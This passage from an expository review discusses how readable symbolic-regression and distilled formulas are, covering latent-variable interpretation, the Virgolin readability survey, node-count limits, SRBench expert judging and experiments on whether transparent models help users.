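$$\dot z_1 = -2z_1 - (z_1 - z_2)$$

gives it a physical meaning. The upper floor loses heat to the outdoors in proportion to $z_1$, and to the lower floor in proportion to the difference between them. If the readings are 10 degrees upstairs and 4 degrees downstairs, the upper floor is cooling at 26 degrees per day. A reader who knows that a window is open upstairs can also correct the equation, because the coefficient 2 must then be too small. As long as $z_1$ had no name, knowing about the window was no help.

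### Giving latent variables a meaning

One remedy is a linear encoder, which Tan and colleagues used in their Lorenz test. It makes each latent variable a weighted sum of the inputs, so the weights show what the variable measures. If each floor has 50 sensors, $z_1$ could have a weight of 1/50 on every upstairs sensor and zero on the rest. But training could spread the weights unevenly over sensors that give nearly the same readings, which would make the pattern hard to recognise.

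Another remedy is to find a formula for the encoder too, either by matching gradients, as Patel and Wetzel do, or by fitting the latent variable's values. This can remove the network from the description altogether, but it is practical only when there are few inputs.

Comparing latent variables with known quantities is easier, but the data have to distinguish between the candidate quantities. In the building, the sum of the two variables shrinks to 14% of its starting value after a day, and their difference shrinks to 2%. The floors are then at nearly the same temperature, so late recordings could not show whether a latent variable measures the temperature of the upper floor or of the whole building.

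The last remedy is to look for facts that do not depend on the choice of variables. With $p = z_1 + z_2$ and $q = z_1 - z_2$, the equations become $\dot p = -2p$ and $\dot q = -4q$. Every coefficient has changed, but both versions have the same half-lives, 8.3 and 4.2 hours. A reader who doesn't know what the variables mean can still compare these times with how fast real buildings cool. Conserved quantities also stay constant whichever variables are used. But a reader can't tell from either kind of fact where in the building the heat is.

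Schönfeld and colleagues interpreted their rainfall equation mainly through its half-lives. They also tried to interpret its coefficients, which is easier than usual because the equation contains measured inputs as well as latent variables. Terms related to temperature were generally the largest. One latent variable responded to humidity near the ground relative to the moisture in the whole air column, balanced by temperature near the surface. This might reflect the conditions that set off storms, but they say such interpretations are difficult, partly because they had put all the inputs on a common scale.

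### A survey of formula readers

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured how well people can read formulas. They recruited 334 people through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and gave each one eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half the questions tested whether people could work out what a formula computes. One asked for the approximate value of

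$$\frac{5x_1 + 1}{\cos(x_2 - 3.14)}$$

at $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 6.28$, which is $-41$. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether its value stays within bounds. People also rated their confidence in each answer.

For formulas of similar structure, Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. This left 73 data points, each based on at least ten answers, to which they fitted

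$$\text{readability} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of nodes, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as sine, and $n_c$ the number of times one of these is directly inside another. Adding "$+\,x$" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of an expression lowers it by 4.1. If the expression is itself a sine or cosine, the drop is 8.6, about the same as for adding nine or ten such terms.

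The fitted formula explained about half the variance in cross-validation. Some of the unexplained variance must be noise from small groups, but these four counts also leave out a good deal of what makes a formula readable. The respondents were probably better at mathematics than most people.

Virgolin and colleagues then used their measure to guide a genetic search on 13 data sets. On nine of them, the most accurate formulas from this search predicted new data significantly better than the most accurate formulas from a search that minimised the number of nodes. The formulas found using the measure were often longer but contained fewer nested functions. The researchers read them and judged them at least as readable as the others, but did not test this on people.

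The variables in the survey didn't stand for anything, so the measure can't account for what variables mean. The expression $-3z_1 + z_2$ scores 77.1, close to the maximum of 78.9, whether or not the reader knows that $z_1$ is the temperature upstairs.

### What node counts miss

Most distillation studies use the number of nodes as their only measure of complexity. The table compares the number of nodes with the readability score, calculated from the formula above. The functions $f$, $g$ and $h$ stand for operations such as sine.

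| Expression | Nodes | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4(x_1 + 6.25)(x_2 - 3.75) + 10.37$ | 11 | 74.4 |
| $0.4x_1x_2 - 1.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 + 1$ | 15 | 72.6 |
| $f(g(h(x)))$ | 4 | 57.6 |
| $f(x) + h(x)\,g(x)$ | 8 | 64.8 |
| $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | 5 | 65.3 |
| $m_1m_2/(r \cdot r)$ | 7 | 76.2 |

The first two expressions are the same function, apart from rounding. They come from a competition that de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues describe in *SRBench++*. The longer one generated the data, and a program called Bingo found the shorter one. Either can be easier to use, depending on the question. The short form shows at once that $x_1$ has no effect when $x_2$ is 3.75, and the long form shows that each unit of $x_1$ lowers the result by 1.5 when $x_2$ is zero.

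Simplifying every formula before measuring its length would not solve the problem. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Call for Action* that SymPy, a widely used algebra program, simplifies unreliably and sometimes makes formulas longer.

The middle pair comes from de Franca and colleagues, who point out that the larger expression can be easier to reason about. The last pair is Newton's law and one of the force laws that Vafa and colleagues distilled from their orbit model. The distilled law is simpler by node count, even though it is meaningless.

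A formula can even be short, accurate and written in familiar variables and still mislead. In the benchmark of Aldeia and colleagues, one formula fitted Johannes Kepler's data on six planets with an $R^2$ of 1.00. In rescaled units, it gives a planet's period as

$$1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78,$$

where $a$ is the distance from the Sun. It has only ten nodes. But the tanh never exceeds 1, so the formula never gives a period above 2.76, whereas under Kepler's law the period keeps growing with distance. Someone who used it for planets farther out would get badly wrong answers.

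Node counts still work as a rough filter, since nobody can follow a formula with a thousand nodes. They are much less useful for choosing between a formula with 5 nodes and one with 20, which is often the choice on a Pareto front.

### Expert judges in competitions

SRBench, a project that compares symbolic regression programs, included human judgement in its 2022 competition. Eight programs produced formulas to forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. An infectious-disease expert rated each formula from 1 to 5 on the statement "I trust this model", and the organisers combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity. A program called uDSR had the highest combined score, 5.75, and the lowest was 2.72. For deaths, uDSR produced a fairly simple linear formula with one product of two variables.

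These results provide little evidence about whether people can understand the formulas. Only one expert judged them, and the screen showed each formula's accuracy, its simplicity score and the name of the program, all of which could have influenced the rating. De Franca and colleagues published only the combined scores, so readers can't check whether the expert trusted shorter formulas more. They also note that experts must first decide what counts as interpretable, and that comparing every pair of models would take far more work.

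The next competition asked teams to explain their formulas. According to Cava Lab's *Symbolic Regression GECCO Competition* (2023), a jury considered each formula's readability and the team's analysis, and gave the four teams average scores between 1.75 and 3.25. A large formula with a very good explanation could beat a small one with a weaker explanation. Judging formulas with their explanations seems closer to how scientists use them, but the scores also measure how well the teams write.

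The 2025 benchmark by Aldeia and colleagues covers 25 programs and 24 data sets, but it measures simplicity by node count and reports no human ratings. Cava Lab's *SRBench* page recommends this edition of the field's main benchmark to researchers who need comparisons for new papers.

### Whether a clear model helps its users

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on what people do with a readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in every version, so only the presentation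 differed.

The participants also saw unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people follow the clear two-feature model more closely? | Did seeing coefficients make people worse at correcting the mistake? |
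|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | No | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to typical US levels | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate first | No | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning about odd apartments | Not reported | Yes without the warning, no with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though the model's estimates for ordinary apartments were better than their own.

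Seeing the coefficients probably distracted people from the apartment itself, which would explain why a warning helped. In the first two experiments, people also did worse with the clear eight-feature model than with the other three versions, both at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. A longer formula may therefore be worse than no formula for someone who has to decide quickly.

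Ratings of trust predicted behaviour poorly. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the clear two-feature model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the eight-feature black box, but they used both models in the same way. This is another reason to be cautious about the expert's trust ratings in the 2022 competition.

The participants were not specialists, and the experiments covered only one kind of model. Scientists who study a formula for weeks may benefit more from it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's coefficients and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms.

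None of the distillation studies described so far, including those from 2025 and 2026, reports testing what people can do with a formula written in latent variables. One could start by giving two groups the same equations, telling only one group what the variables mean, and asking both to predict the effect of a change such as the open window.

### Whether a short formula exists

Many researchers regard a compact law as the best kind of explanation. They can solve it, derive consequences from it and apply it to unobserved cases. De Franca and colleagues describe the ideal model as the one that fits well with the fewest parameters, which makes it a compressed summary of the data. They add that an expert still has to supply its meaning.

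The opposing view is that complex behaviour has no short faithful formula, and a counting argument supports it. Six yes-or-no inputs have 64 combinations, so there are $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, functions that give a yes-or-no output for each combination. There are only about $5.5 \times 10^{12}$ formulas of up to 15 nodes that use three operators ("and", "or" and "exclusive or"), the six variables and one constant, so at most one function in three million has a formula that short.

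This does not settle the question for any particular network, because trained networks are not random functions. Many of them model physical systems that obey short laws, and an approximate formula may be good enough.

Failed searches are weak evidence too. In the 2022 competition, one of the test functions was

$$\frac{0.4x_1x_2 - 1.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 + 1}{0.2(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + 1}.$$

The target formula has 27 nodes, and no program recovered it, although most found formulas with an $R^2$ above 0.9. There is the same uncertainty in the rainfall study by Schönfeld and colleagues, where a network predicted the latent variables' rates of change much better than the best formula did. The remaining structure may be too complicated for a short formula, or the search may have missed one. The linear equation they finally chose was easier to interpret but described the encoder even less closely.
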